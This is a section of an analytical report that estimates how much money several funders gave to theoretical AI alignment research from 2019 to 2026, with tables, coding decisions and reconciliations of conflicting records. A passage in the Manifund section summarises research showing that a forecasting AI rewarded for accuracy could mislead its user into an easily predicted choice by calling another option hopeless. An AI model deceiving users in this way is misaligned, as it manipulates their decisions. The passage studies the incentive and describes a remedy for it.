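Sam Eisenstat's programme received the most. John Wentworth, who studies why different minds might arrive at the same concepts, and his collaborator David Lorell received separate awards. James Payor works on formal logic, including how programs that can reason about each other might cooperate. CORAL, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, is developing a mathematical theory of learning agents. AFFINE, the Agent Foundations Field Network, received one award for "Technical Research" and one for "Algorithm Design". The second is less clearly theoretical alignment research, since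 the label could describe much of computer science.

The growth since 2024 came from several groups of evaluators. Both rounds had a Main Track with six recommenders, and a Freedom Track and a Fairness Track with three each. The fund also used a "synthetic mean recommender", a simulated evaluator whose value curves are the average of everybody else's. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) and its counterpart for 2025 list how much each of these recommended for every successful applicant:

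| Evaluators | Core theory, 2024 | Share of their total | Core theory, 2025 | Share of their total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $142,000 | 1.2% | $634,000 | 4.2% |
| Freedom Track | $254,000 | 7.7% | $691,000 | 4.9% |
| Fairness Track | $0 | 0% | $0 | 0% |
| Synthetic mean | $38,000 | 2.2% | $342,000 | 9.6% |

In 2024 the Freedom Track supplied most of the core money, including all of the award to Eisenstat. The share of its recommendations that went to theory fell in 2025, but the amount rose because its total recommendations more than quadrupled, from $3.29 million to $13.99 million. The Main Track's total grew by only a quarter, and its recommendations for theory grew because theory's share more than tripled.

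The Main Track's membership had also changed. The four people named for 2025 included two leaders of MIRI, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, and none of the three named for 2024 (Scott Alexander, Benjamin Todd and Deger Turan). People who have spent years around agent foundations are probably more willing to fund it. But the lists include only successful applicants, so Wentworth, Lorell and CORAL may not have applied in 2024. Two rounds aren't enough to tell whether the change of panel or a change of applicants made the difference. The 2026 round again supported Eisenstat, Payor and AFFINE, which is mild evidence that the shift was not a one-off.

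The core awards of 2025 are also more certain than most in that round, because speculation grants already covered about 37 per cent of the core money when the Survival and Flourishing Fund announced its recommendations, compared with about 21 per cent for the round as a whole. Wentworth was due $258,000 and already had a speculation grant of $200,000. Payor had a speculation grant of $210,000, slightly more than the final recommendation.

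### Recipients with no description

Three recipients in 2025 are hard to classify because the fund's records don't indicate what they do. The fund recommended $564,000 for Medronho, $338,000 for Missing Measures and $160,000 for Augur, each for "General support".

The organizations that receive the money don't show whether the awards to Medronho, Missing Measures and Augur funded theory. Ashgro handles Medronho's award and those to CORAL and AFFINE, but also those to AI Safety Camp. Lightcone Infrastructure receives the money for Missing Measures and for Wentworth and Lorell, but also for AI Lab Watch, which is not a theory project. Augur is a company and receives its own award. The evaluators' preferences don't settle the question either. Nearly all of Medronho's recommendation came from the Freedom Track and all of Augur's from the Main Track, and both tracks funded policy, journalism and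 biology as well as theory.

All three therefore stay outside the count. Together they received $1,062,000. If all three were theorists, the core total for 2025 would rise from $1.67 million to $2.73 million, and the narrow count for the whole period would rise to $4.29 million. It is unlikely that all three belong in the count, but one of them easily could.

The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute presents a similar but smaller problem, with $345,000 on the list across 2024 and 2025. Its name suggests mathematics and philosophy but not AI, so it is also excluded.

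### Matching pledges in 2025

More than half of the broad count for 2025 was money that recipients would get only if they raised money elsewhere. None of the core awards had that condition. The pledges were:

| Recipient | Code | Unconditional award | Matching pledge | Fund's dollars per outside dollar | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timaeus | Theory-led | $70,000 | $206,000 | 0.75 | September 2026 |
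| Live Theory | Theory-led | $58,000 | $70,000 | 1 | December 2025 |
| MIRI | Adjacent | $0 | $1,607,000 | 1 | December 2025 |
| PIBBSS | Adjacent | $20,000 | $994,000 | 1 | June 2026 |
| Alignment of Complex Systems | Adjacent | $400,000 | $306,000 | 1.5 | December 2025 |
| ALTER | Adjacent | $60,000 | $22,000 | 1 | March 2026 |
| Topos | Adjacent | $200,000 | $20,000 | 1 | September 2026 |

If every pledge had lapsed, the broad count for 2025 would have fallen from $5.90 million to $2.68 million and the middle count from $2.07 million to $1.80 million. The narrow count would have stayed at $1.67 million.

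PIBBSS is the most extreme case apart from MIRI. Only $20,000 of its $1,014,000 award was unconditional, and it had already received that much as a speculation grant. The full award looks like one of the largest for alignment research that year, but to collect the remaining $994,000, PIBBSS had to raise an equal amount from other donors by the end of June 2026. Timaeus chose a lower matching rate and had to raise about $275,000 from other donors to receive its $206,000. The Alignment of Complex Systems group had the easiest terms, since $204,000 in donations would bring it $306,000.

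MIRI's pledge has two published values. The running list marks all $1,607,000 as a pledge, but in its announcement of the round, the fund split the same total into a pledge of $1,392,000 and a speculation grant of $215,000. The fund also reported that $0.88 million of the round's speculation grants were subject to matching. MIRI's $215,000 may have been part of that amount, which would explain why the list shows the whole award as conditional.

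The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* allows partial claims but sets a minimum payment of $10,000 in matching funds per quarter, which small pledges could fail to meet. If Topos had raised $7,000 in each of three quarters, it would have passed its $20,000 target without qualifying for a payment in any of them. Pledges are also not legally binding.

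Money from Tallinn, or from any organisation he funds, does not qualify for a match. This presumably rules out grants from the Long-Term Future Fund. For a group that depends on this small circle of funders, the most obvious donors may therefore be ineligible.

Pledges affected the size of awards as well as the chance of payment. The S-Process algorithm first calculates what each applicant would receive without matching, and how much good the recommenders think that money would do. It then adds the good that outside donations would do if the pledge attracted them. It divides this total by the original estimate to get a "leverage multiplier", and scales up the recommenders' value curves by that multiplier before allotting the money.

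If the recommenders think that $100,000 for a group would do 10 units of good, and that the extra donations from a matching campaign would do another 5, the multiplier is 1.5. The group then competes for money as if each dollar did 50% more good. An applicant who asks for an ordinary grant has a multiplier of 1. Tallinn introduced the scheme to push applicants towards other donors because the fund's money was becoming "ridiculously contested" (Tallinn 2025, *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*).

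Few lone theorists have donors to approach or staff to run a campaign, so they are badly placed to use a scheme like this. None of the seven core awards in 2025 included a pledge, so none of those applicants got the boost. The awards to PIBBSS and MIRI probably would have been smaller without it, so the adjacent total for 2025 doesn't reliably show how much the evaluators valued those groups compared with earlier years.

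As early as 2020, the fund listed $295,000 for Topos as "Conditional Support", without stating the conditions. The broad count includes that money too.

### Lightspeed's awards

Lightspeed received about 600 requests in 2023. Applicants asked for a total of about $150 million as their standard request and said they could use up to about $350 million. One evaluator thought $15 million to $20 million of the requests met the standard used in earlier rounds at other funds. Lightspeed recommended $9.62 million, so it left out a good deal of work that people in the process considered worth funding.

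About five evaluators divided the money. Each started with a budget and spent it as if nobody else were taking part. If four of them each gave the same project its first $1,000, the project received $1,000 rather than $4,000, so each evaluator paid $250 and got $750 back to spend on their next choice. The process repeated until there was almost nothing left to refund.

The only public record of the awards is a table that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) included in its own announcement. When somebody later asked for a list, Lightspeed's organisers pointed to that table and said they hadn't published their own. For 68 of the 95 recipients, the grant purpose column still reads "TBD via Lightspeed Grant announcement". A coder has little information beyond a short title, usually a surname and two or three words.

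| Award | Total | First tranche | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | $493,000 | $438,000 | Core |
| Hebbar Cognition Theory | $269,200 | $203,200 | Core |
| Payor Alignment Research | $266,000 | $210,000 | Core |
| Jha Agent Foundations Research | $100,400 | $85,400 | Core |
| Shard Theory Model Internals | $116,500 | $96,500 | Theory-led |
| Carroll Developmental Interpretability | $50,900 | $31,900 | Theory-led |
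| Fox Agency Research | $32,500 | $31,500 | Theory-led |
| Timaeus | $29,400 | $0 | Theory-led |
| Agency Foundations Hackathon | $9,000 | $9,000 | Theory-led |
| ALTER | $339,900 | $316,900 | Adjacent |
| Alignment of Complex Systems | $231,500 | $185,500 | Adjacent |

Under these codes, the narrow count is $1.13 million, the middle count $1.37 million and the broad count $1.94 million. Core theory was almost 12 per cent of Lightspeed's recommendations, compared with 2 per cent of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's. Most core theorists are individuals or very small groups, which probably explains part of the difference, because Lightspeed had a short application and accepted individuals without a charity behind them. It offered to arrange a fiscal sponsor for those who needed one.

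These codes are less certain than those for the main list. Jha's title names the field, "agent foundations", and Orthogonal's work is well known. "Cognition Theory" probably describes conceptual work, but a theory of cognition could also come from experiments on trained models. Payor's title doesn't indicate a method, and the award counts as core only because the recipient seems to be the James Payor whom the fund supported in 2025. Without Hebbar and Payor, the narrow count would be $593,400. Fox's title names the subject of agent foundations but not the method, so that award goes in the next tier out, theory-led work.

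The count could also be too low. It excludes six other awards, worth $584,200 in total, whose titles mention only "alignment research" or "AI safety research", and some of that money may well have paid for theory. The largest of the six are $244,500 for Wang and $191,000 for Carey. The count also excludes "Shai Interpretability Research" ($75,500), because interpretability is usually experimental. That may have been an early award to Adam Shai, who later co-founded Simplex, in which case it belongs with the theory-led work.

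Even allowing for these doubts, Lightspeed's grants mean that support for named theorists began two years earlier than the main list suggests, then dropped sharply when Lightspeed did not run again. The only core theory funding on the main list in 2023 is $55,000 for Orthogonal. But Lightspeed settled its amounts first, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund took them into account in its own round to avoid overfunding anybody who had applied to both. An applicant whom Lightspeed had already funded would naturally get little or nothing from the Fund. Across both, core theory received about $1.13 million in 2023, more than in 2022 and 2024 combined.

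### Orthogonal's four amounts

It is hard to tell from these records how much a single award was worth. For Orthogonal, the main list gives $55,000. The table for the 2023 round gives $493,000 from Lightspeed, followed by $438,000 in brackets, and $0 in the column for the fund's own money, followed by $275,000 in brackets.

The bracketed $438,000 is the first of two Lightspeed tranches, so the second was $493,000 minus $438,000, or $55,000, which is the figure on the main list. The bracketed $275,000 is a speculation grant that Orthogonal received before either process had finished.

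According to a footnote, where a speculation grant was larger than the second tranche and the fund's own recommendation, it replaced both. Orthogonal was therefore due the speculation grant of $275,000 and the first tranche of $438,000, a total of $713,000.

So the $55,000 on the main list is the only part of the award that Orthogonal was not meant to receive separately. Someone who used only that list would underestimate the group's funding by a factor of thirteen. Adding the main list to Lightspeed's total would give $548,000. That figure counts the second tranche twice but is still $165,000 too low, because it omits the speculation grant.

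### Money on both lists

The second tranche also explains other rows for 2023. The main list shows $58,000 for the Alignment of Complex Systems group, which is the $12,000 recommended by the fund's own process plus Lightspeed's second tranche of $46,000 ($231,500 minus $185,500). Timaeus is listed at $455,000, rounded from $455,400, of which $426,000 came from the fund and $29,400 from Lightspeed. ALTER received nothing from the fund's own process that round, and its listed $23,000 equals its second tranche.

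The whole round follows the same pattern. The rows for the second half of 2023 add up to $11.16 million, but the fund's process recommended only $9.16 million. The difference almost exactly matches the $1,997,259 in second tranches from Lightspeed to 23 organisations. The main list omits the first tranches and everything Lightspeed recommended for the 68 individuals and small projects whose purposes are still listed as "TBD".

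Adding Lightspeed's $9.62 million to the fund's row-by-row list therefore counts about $2 million twice. The overlap for theory is small because Lightspeed paid most of its theory money in first tranches or to individuals. It is $55,000 in the narrow count, $84,400 in the middle count and $153,400 in the broad count.

Speculation grants cause a different error, and the main list treats them differently from year to year. For 2024, it gives the larger of the speculation grant and the recommendation. The laboratory at the Australian National University is listed at $480,000, the amount of its speculation grant, although the evaluators recommended only $32,000. For the second half of 2023 and for 2025, the list gives the recommendation even where a larger speculation grant replaced it. Topos is listed at $4,000 for late 2023 but was due $70,000. Outside theory, a physics and AI group at the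 Massachusetts Institute of Technology is listed at $223,000, though Tallinn had already awarded it $1 million.

Among the theory grants, three need correcting for this: Orthogonal by $220,000, Topos by $66,000 and Payor's 2025 award by $8,000. With those corrections, and with the overlap removed, the two records combine as follows:

| | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund's list | $3,225,000 | $5,404,000 | $19,698,000 |
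| Lightspeed's awards | $1,128,600 | $1,366,900 | $1,938,300 |
| Second tranches on both lists | −$55,000 | −$84,400 | −$153,400 |
| Speculation grants missing from the totals | +$228,000 | +$228,000 | +$294,000 |
| Combined | $4,526,600 | $6,914,500 | $21,776,900 |

These figures are still mostly recommendations. The broad count includes about $3.2 million of matching pledges from 2025, which the main list still gives at full value without showing how much of each the recipient claimed. Without those pledges, the combined broad count would be about $18.6 million and the middle count about $6.6 million.

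Some of Tallinn's money may be missing from both lists. Tallinn reported $51 million of grants in 2024, while the main list shows about $39.2 million from him for that year. Some of the difference is probably timing, since grants can take months to pay out after the fund recommends them. But Tallinn can also give outside the fund, and a theorist funded that way would not appear in either list.

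## Payout reports and grant database: the Long-Term Future Fund

Of the $11.7 million in Long-Term Future Fund grants coded row by row, $0.72 million, or about 6 per cent, went to core theory. Including theory-led work raises the total to $1.51 million, and adding adjacent work raises it to $1.99 million. Scaling up to everything the fund gave from 2019 to 2025 gives an estimate of roughly $2 million for core theory.

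### Reasons in one record, single lines in the other

The fund's managers published occasional payout reports, each of which listed a batch of grants and explained some of them at length. The manager who had evaluated a grant described the applicant's plan, the case for funding it and any doubts.

The other record is EA Funds' *Grants Database*, which anyone can download. It gives a name, an amount and a one-line statement of purpose for each grant. It holds 1,591 grants from 2017 to 2025 across all the funds that EA Funds runs, including those for animal welfare and global health. Lundin (2026), in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, puts the Long-Term Future Fund's lifetime count at more than 820. The database lists grants that EA Funds has "recommended", not confirmed payments.

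The fund explained a smaller share of its grants as it grew. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) covers 27 grants and discusses many of them in detail. For January 2022 to April 2023, Bergal and the other managers wrote up 15 grants and published a table of 261 rows, each with a one-line statement of purpose like those in the database. Only one of the 13 core theory grants in that table has a write-up.

The coding covers both of these batches completely. Together they contain about a third of all the money the fund ever gave.

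### Some worked codings

The classification of Adam Shimi's $60,000 grant depends on its write-up. The grant's one-line purpose describes a year of independent alignment research "to help transition from theoretical CS to AI research", and a coder with only that line would exclude it as a career change. In the write-up, Adam Gleave, who evaluated the grant, explained that Shimi planned to formalise goal-directedness, or define exactly what it means for a system to pursue a goal. Gleave doubted that anyone would find a definition everybody accepted, but thought the attempts would expose hidden assumptions. The grant therefore counts as core theory, and it makes up nearly two-thirds of the core money in the May 2021 batch.

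Alex Turner's grants fall under several codes. The fund gave him $30,000 for a "Limited Agent Foundations" thesis, which is core because the title names the field and the work is mathematical. Two further grants of $30,000 are core for the same reason. One, in 2020, funded work on when AI designs would seek power over their surroundings. The other, in the 2021 batch, funded work to formalise the problem of side effects, or how an agent can complete a task without disrupting everything else. In March 2023 he and his team received $115,411 for work on steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity. This grant is outside the count because the work is experimental. In April 2023 the fund approved a theory-led grant of $220,000 for Turner to combine the study of models' internals with shard theory, an account of how rewards during training shape a system's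 values.

Oliver Habryka, who evaluated Turner's later grants, disagreed with most of Turner's research directions. He still thought these were probably among the fund's best grants, partly because Turner's results had shown that a direction Habryka expected to fail was more promising than he had thought. The $100,000 grant to Vanessa Kosoy depended even more on trust, because Habryka had found nobody who could explain her research agenda simply. The agenda tries to derive guarantees about AI systems from the mathematics of learning. Habryka relied on references and on the quality of her comments elsewhere. The grant covered half of Kosoy's pay for two years and MIRI covered the other half, so MIRI was still funding some pure theory in 2023.

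John Wentworth received two grants, the first coded as theory-led and the second as core. In 2021 he received $35,000 to develop tools for testing the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim about shared concepts at the centre of his work. Four of the six managers gave this application the highest possible score. The grant is theory-led because its purpose was to test an empirical claim that came from a theory. In September 2022 he received $180,000 for "research in applications of natural abstraction". This grant is core because its description has no mention of experiments and most of Wentworth's work was conceptual. It is the largest core grant in either batch, and coding it as theory-led would reduce the narrow count by a quarter.

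Two grants on the same problem can also be classified differently. The retreat for winners of the Eliciting Latent Knowledge contest counts as theory-led. In 2023, a team of four received $167,480 to extend a paper on finding a direction in a model's internal activity that tracks whether a statement is true. The managers saw this as work on latent knowledge too, but it is excluded because it consisted of experiments.

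The convention on stated purposes excludes $48,000 for the Center for Human-Compatible AI because the money was for research engineers, although the center's general awards from the Survival and Flourishing Fund are coded as adjacent. The convention is harder to apply to the $316,000 for MATS, whose entry in the table describes "scaling the number of alignment theorists". The mentors at the time included Wentworth, Stuart Armstrong and Mark Xu, but also Elizabeth Barnes, whose own work was on evaluations. This report excludes the MATS money, but coding it as adjacent on the basis of that description would raise the broad count to $2.31 million.

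### The tally

Amounts are in thousands of dollars. The last column covers every grant in the batch, whatever its cause.

| Batch | Core theory | Theory-led work | Adjacent work | All grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported May 2021 | **92**: Shimi 60, Turner 30, Carauleanu 2 | **38**: Wentworth 35, Reber 3 | 0 | 1,651 |
| 2022 | **421**: Wentworth 180, Udell 100, Herrmann 64, Ryan 25, Johannes Mayer 24, Petersen 21, anonymous 8 | **427**: Bushnaq and colleagues 125, latent knowledge retreat 72, Steiner 50, Pochinkov 50, Brown 47, Smith 40, Hahnemann and Ademi 26, Zarncke 17 | **291**: PIBBSS 180, Wache 62, Matthias Mayer 24, Hallgren 15, Malyasova 4, Oliver Zhang 4, Lopez-Wild 3 | 7,567 |
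| January to April 2023 | **203**: Kosoy 100, Leake 30, Tumas 30, MacDermott 24, Harwood 11, Altair 8 | **329**: Turner 220, Bushnaq 73, Schimpf 29, Carroll 8 | **186**: PIBBSS 100, Xiang 30, Marks 26, anonymous 14, Kokotajlo 10, Godoy 6 | 2,462 |
| Total | **717** (16 grants) | **795** (14 grants) | **477** (13 grants) | 11,680 (288 grants) |

The core grants fund work such as a doctorate on embedded agency, which concerns agents that are part of the world they reason about, and an attempt to turn intuitions about "goals, wanting, abilities" into concepts that apply to computers. Several theory-led grants are listed with a theoretical subject but no method. Charlie Steiner's, for example, is described only as "researching value learning", which could mean essays or experiments. Grants that combine research with study are classed as adjacent, as is the $4,400 for Viktoria Malyasova to learn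 infra-Bayesianism, a part of Kosoy's theory. A $100,000 grant for a video game about the off-switch problem is excluded because the game was meant to explain the problem to the public.

Core theory's share was 6 per cent, between the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2 per cent and Lightspeed's 12 per cent. Nearly all of the core grants went to individuals, and the median was $27,500, compared with $202,000 for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's core awards in 2025. Managers commonly aimed to pay about 70 per cent of what the person could earn in industry, so a typical core grant covered a few months of a theorist's time.

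By the middle count, theory's share of the money rose from 11 per cent in 2022 to 22 per cent over four months in early 2023. Most of that increase comes from Turner's $220,000 grant, which the fund had approved but not yet paid when the managers published their report. Without it, the share for those four months would be 13 per cent.

### Grants for "alignment research"

Of the 261 rows for 2022 and early 2023, 25 describe the research only as work on AI alignment or AI safety. These total $714,452, and five of them support doctorates. The largest is $96,000 for Garrett Baker to "work on alignment research" for a year.

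Another 21 rows, worth $630,421, are for study, upskilling or a career change, with no mention of which part of alignment the person would take up. Helping people to learn about catastrophic risks was one of the fund's charitable purposes, so an applicant did not need a research plan to qualify. A few of these people probably went into theory. Brian Porter, for example, received $60,000 to move from academic philosophy into alignment research. A philosopher seems more likely than most to do conceptual work, but his row doesn't mention any.

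None of these 46 grants is in the count, and together they are worth more than twice as much as the core theory grants from the same months:

| Treatment of the unclear rows, January 2022 to April 2023 | Narrow count |
|---|---|
| Exclude all of them | $0.62M |
| Count the 25 research rows as core | $1.34M |
| Count the study and career rows as core too | $1.97M |

The last figure is surely far too high. Among grants for technical alignment research with a stated topic, core theory received a little under a fifth of the money. If the 25 research rows had the same mix, they would add about $130,000 to the narrow count. The study grants have no similar benchmark, though many of those with a stated subject are for studying machine learning.

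Three other excluded rows name a topic but could describe either kind of research. The clearest case is $40,000 for Jeremy Gillen to work on "solving alignment problems in model based RL" (reinforcement learning in which a system learns a model of its surroundings and plans with it). That work could involve proofs, code or both. The three rows total $120,383.

### What the fund withheld

The fund protected its grantees' privacy in more than one way, and some of these lose much more information than others.

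In the table for 2022 and early 2023, 69 rows list the recipient as "Anonymous". These grants total $2.13 million, about a fifth of the money in the table. A coder can still classify them because the table lists their purposes and amounts. For example, one grant of $7,645 is core theory because it was for research on the assumptions behind most existing work on alignment and AI forecasting.

Another 52 grantees asked the fund not to report on their grants publicly at all. Bergal gives only their combined value, $1.41 million. It is unclear how much of it, if any, went to theory, and the tally leaves these grants out. They averaged about $27,000, compared with $38,000 for the grants in the table.

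The fund referred some applications elsewhere, and these dropped out of its records. In the May 2021 batch, the managers sent two grants worth $120,000 to private funders, who EA Funds explained need not report publicly. In the next report, which covered sixteen months, they referred two more, worth $501,000, to other funders for evaluation. If any of that money went to a theorist, it may not appear in any public list.

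The table also seems to be missing a few grants that the fund did not mean to leave out. The 261 rows and the 52 unreported grantees add up to 313, but the fund paid 327 grants. Together they total $11.44 million, about $0.7 million less than the fund paid. At least one possible omission is a grant to a theorist, a $31,500 supplement for Turner's fellowship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Habryka mentions and dates to 2022.

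### Three totals for the same sixteen months

Bergal reports that the fund recommended $13.0 million in grants for January 2022 to April 2023 and paid $12.16 million. A heading above those figures lists the total as $12.6 million.

Unpaid grants account for $329,000 of the $840,000 gap between the first two. Of the grants they wrote up, the managers marked three as approved but not yet paid: Turner's $220,000, $98,000 for Jeffrey Ladish to start an organisation assessing AI risks, and $10,840 for a workshop on consciousness and AI. Adding the $501,000 that the fund referred elsewhere gives $830,000, which matches the gap, allowing for rounding. That could be a coincidence, since Bergal does not say whether the recommended total includes referrals.

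The $12.6 million figure is harder to explain. It is about halfway between the other two, and no combination of the published amounts produces it. It appears beside a count of 327 grantees, which matches the number of grants paid, so it may be an earlier estimate that nobody updated. The right figure for measuring spending is $12.16 million.

Individual amounts also differ between the table and the write-up. The retreat for the latent knowledge contest is listed at $72,000 in the table and $54,543 in the write-up, under different recipients' names, so a coder could mistake it for two events and count it twice. Solomon Sia's work on prediction markets is listed at $138,000 in one and $71,000 in the other. The tally uses the table's amounts throughout.

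### From two batches to seven years

Manifund says in its survey of funders that the fund gave around $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024. That appears to conflict with the fund's payments for 2022 and early 2023, which ran at more than $9 million a year.

| Period | Total | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $1.4M spent | $1.4M |
| January 2022 to April 2023 | $12.16M paid | $9.1M |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | $5.36M paid | $5.9M |
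| 2025 | about $1.2M in the database | $1.2M |

Manifund's range fits the period after April 2023 well. It is too low for 2022, when the publicly listed grants alone came to $7.6 million, and much too high for 2020. The fund's spending slowed during 2023 because it was short of money. It had been spending about $1 million a month that spring, but by early July had less than $1 million in reserve. The managers paused roughly the weakest 40 per cent of the grants they wanted to make, and began reducing the fund's dependence on Open Philanthropy, which had supplied about 45 per cent of its 2022 funding.

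The fund's lifetime total allows a rough estimate of its spending on theory from 2019 to 2025. Lundin puts that total at just under $35 million since 2017. Subtracting about $1 million for 2026 and an assumed $1 million for the years before 2019 leaves about $33 million. The two coded batches cover $11.7 million of that. For the other $21.3 million, the central figures below use the average shares from the coded grants.

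| Count | Coded grants | Share applied to the rest | Estimate for 2019 to 2025 | Central figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | $0.72M | 5.6 to 9.3% | $1.9M to $2.7M | $2.0M |
| Middle | $1.51M | 7.9 to 21.6% | $3.2M to $6.1M | $4.3M |
| Broad | $1.99M | 7.9 to 29.2% | $3.7M to $8.2M | $5.6M |

Most of the shares are the lowest and highest from the May 2021 batch, 2022 and early 2023, but the 9.3 per cent at the top of the narrow range comes from 2020. The fund gave Turner $30,000 that year for work on power-seeking, and it gave Kosoy about $100,000 late in the year. Those two grants make up about 9 per cent of the year's $1.4 million, and there may have been others.

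The earliest years could therefore have been more theoretical than the coded batches, but the fund spent too little in them to change the estimate much. If a quarter of the 2020 money had gone to core theory, the central narrow figure would rise by less than $0.3 million. The period from May 2023 to the end of 2024 adds more uncertainty. The fund had raised its standards by then, and Bergal estimated that the new standards would have ruled out 28 per cent of the earlier 2022 grants. Nobody has reported whether theorists did better or worse than other applicants under them.

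The range does not account for coding mistakes or for the rows that say only "alignment research". Lundin also does not say whether the $35 million includes private grants, or whether it is the amount recommended or the amount paid.

### Decline and closure

The fund's last payout report with explanations covers May 2023 to March 2024. For the remaining 21 months of the period, the database is the only public record. A grant like Shimi's, which only the write-up identified as theory, would probably be excluded if the fund had made it then.

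The database lists 20 grants in 2025, worth about $1.2 million in total. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended more than that for core theory alone in the same year. If the shares used above held in 2025, the Long-Term Future Fund would have spent about $70,000 to $110,000 on core theory that year, enough for three or four grants of its usual size.

Those 2025 figures could still rise, because EA Funds adds some grants late. Manifund reports that the 2026 total rose from $0.3 million to $0.69 million within two weeks, when EA Funds added seven grants from the first quarter. A separate chart from EA Funds shows $1.52 million for 2026. Even if the 2025 figure doubled, it would be less than half the fund's earlier pace.

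A shortage of money does not seem to explain the drop, at least by the end. When the fund closed in August 2026, it still had about $3.7 million, roughly three times what it gave in 2025. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), an outgoing manager attributed the closure mostly to how the managers wanted to spend their time. They had always made grants alongside other jobs, and those jobs had come to seem more valuable. Other funders had also begun making many grants for technical safety and career changes.

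The same manager said that grants to individuals, to companies or for work close to policy could create legal risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which the fund belonged to. These grants took a disproportionate amount of time, and the manager had started to avoid considering some of them. This problem bears directly on lone theorists, and almost every core grant in the coded batches went to an individual.

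About $2.8 million of the remaining money was to go to existing applicants and long-term projects, mostly through the first round of Lightcone Commons. This new grant process uses a version of the S-Process and accepts applications from individuals. The other $0.9 million or so went to the Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds launched as a replacement, with Lowe Lundin as its full-time head.

The new Transformative AI Fund also accepts applications from individuals and expects most of its grants to be below $150,000, so a theorist could apply for the kind of grant the old fund used to make. It puts more emphasis than the old fund on helping new organisations start, because Lundin argues that the field has plenty of programmes for developing people but too few organisations. He has promised quarterly reports whose totals include private grants. As of 1 November 2026, the fund had not published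 its first report, and none of its grants had appeared in the database.

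## Public transaction records: Manifund

According to Manifund's unusually open records, its regrantors gave about $4.3 million from 2023 to 2025, of which roughly $40,000 went to core theory. That figure rises to about $420,000 with theory-led work included, and to about $480,000 with adjacent work as well.

### What each entry shows

Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists the date, regrantor, project and amount of every regrant. Each project has a page with the applicant's proposal and, often, the regrantor's reasons for funding it. By mid-2026 the list held 331 regrants to 201 projects, totaling $5.1 million, or an average of about $15,000 per regrant and $25,000 per project. About half of the regrants in the latest cycle were for $5,000 or less.

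When a grant's title doesn't make clear how to code it, the proposal or the resulting paper can. In September 2023 Rubi Hudson received four months of funding for "Avoiding Incentives for Performative Prediction in AI", a title that could easily describe a machine learning project. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) studied what happens when someone asks an AI system to predict the result of each available action and then chooses an action.

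Suppose action A would succeed 60 per cent of the time and action B only 5 per cent. An honest forecast has an expected squared error of 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24, for A and 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.05, for B. A system rewarded for accuracy therefore does better if its user chooses B. It can get the user to choose B by forecasting that A is hopeless, and nobody will test that forecast because nobody will try A.

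Hudson proved that zero-sum competition between several systems removes this incentive. If each system's score is its own accuracy minus its rival's, steering the user towards B helps both equally, so neither gains. The project included experiments, but the proof doesn't depend on them, so the grant counts as core theory.

Manifund publishes every regrant, so it has advised regrantors to send any grant unsuited to publication through another funder, such as the Long-Term Future Fund. A count based on Manifund's records would therefore miss grants to theorists who wanted privacy.

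### Regrants, gifts and money passing through

Donors moved $6 million through Manifund in 2025. This is several times what its regrantors gave that year, because the site handles three kinds of money.

A regrant comes out of a regrantor's budget. Manifund chooses many of the regrantors, but donors can also choose their own. In 2023 an anonymous donor chose five and funded their budgets, which were up to about $400,000 each. According to its review of 2023, Manifund then chose eleven more and gave them budgets of about $50,000 each, mainly from a general support grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

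The second kind is gifts from individuals. In 2023, about 40 people gave $95,000 directly to projects, or 5 per cent of that year's grant money.

The third kind comes from funders that have already chosen their grantees and use Manifund to make the payment. The $1.75 million from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund in 2025, which covered 17 grants, was of this kind. The fund also pays grants through other channels. Manifund has also handled payments for the grants programme of the blog Astral Codex Ten.

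Only the regrants belong in a total for Manifund. Manifund ran the regranting programme, raised money for it and chose many of the regrantors, so it acted as a funder. It acted more like a bank for the Tactical Opportunities Fund, so counting that money would credit Manifund with another funder's grants.

The total excludes individual gifts because counting them would also require counting gifts made by bank transfer, which nobody lists. This exclusion is a closer call, since $10,000 from an individual donor pays for as much of a theorist's time as $10,000 from a regrantor.

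Recipients' own pages don't separate the three kinds. The Manifund page *Rubi Hudson* shows nine donations in 2026 to a later project, "Principled Agents", ranging from $50 to $40,000 and totaling $62,750. The log labels all of them "Project donation", so a coder has to check the regrantors' list to find out which were regrants.

### A "2025" that ends in June 2026

Manifund sorts its regrants into yearly cycles, and the one it calls 2025 runs from April 2025 to June 2026. When Manifund wrote, in an appeal for its 2026 programme, that 13 regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025, it was apparently using the same cycle. Adding up the 146 rows by date gives a different picture:

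| Period | Regrants | All causes | Theory, broad count |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to December 2025 | 99 | $1.14M | $162,000 |
| January to June 2026 | 47 | $0.84M | $10,000 |
| Whole "2025" cycle | 146 | $1.98M | $172,000 |

More than two-fifths of the cycle's money went out in 2026. The largest item was $365,000 from five regrantors in February 2026 for Forethought, which studies how the world should handle the arrival of superintelligent AI. The research is conceptual, but it concerns strategy rather than the design or goals of AI systems, so the count would exclude it regardless of date.

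The correction removes hardly any theory funding, so theory's share rises from 9 per cent to 14 per cent. Any regrants from January to March 2025 belong to the previous cycle, so the calendar-year total for 2025 is somewhat higher than $1.14 million.

### The tally

Amounts are in thousands of dollars.

| Period | Core theory | Theory-led work | Adjacent work | All regrants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
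| 2023 | **30**: Hudson | **154**: Timaeus 143, singular learning theory resources 11 | 0 | 1,917 |
| 2024 to March 2025 (estimate) | **12** | **107** | **17** | 1,200 |
| April to December 2025 | 0 | **120**: Acausal research 70, Synthesizing Standalone World-Models 40, Virtue-Ethical Rationality 10 | **42**: PIBBSS 25, Groundless Alignment Residency 15, Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars 2 | 1,140 |
| Total | **42** | **381** | **59** | 4,257 |

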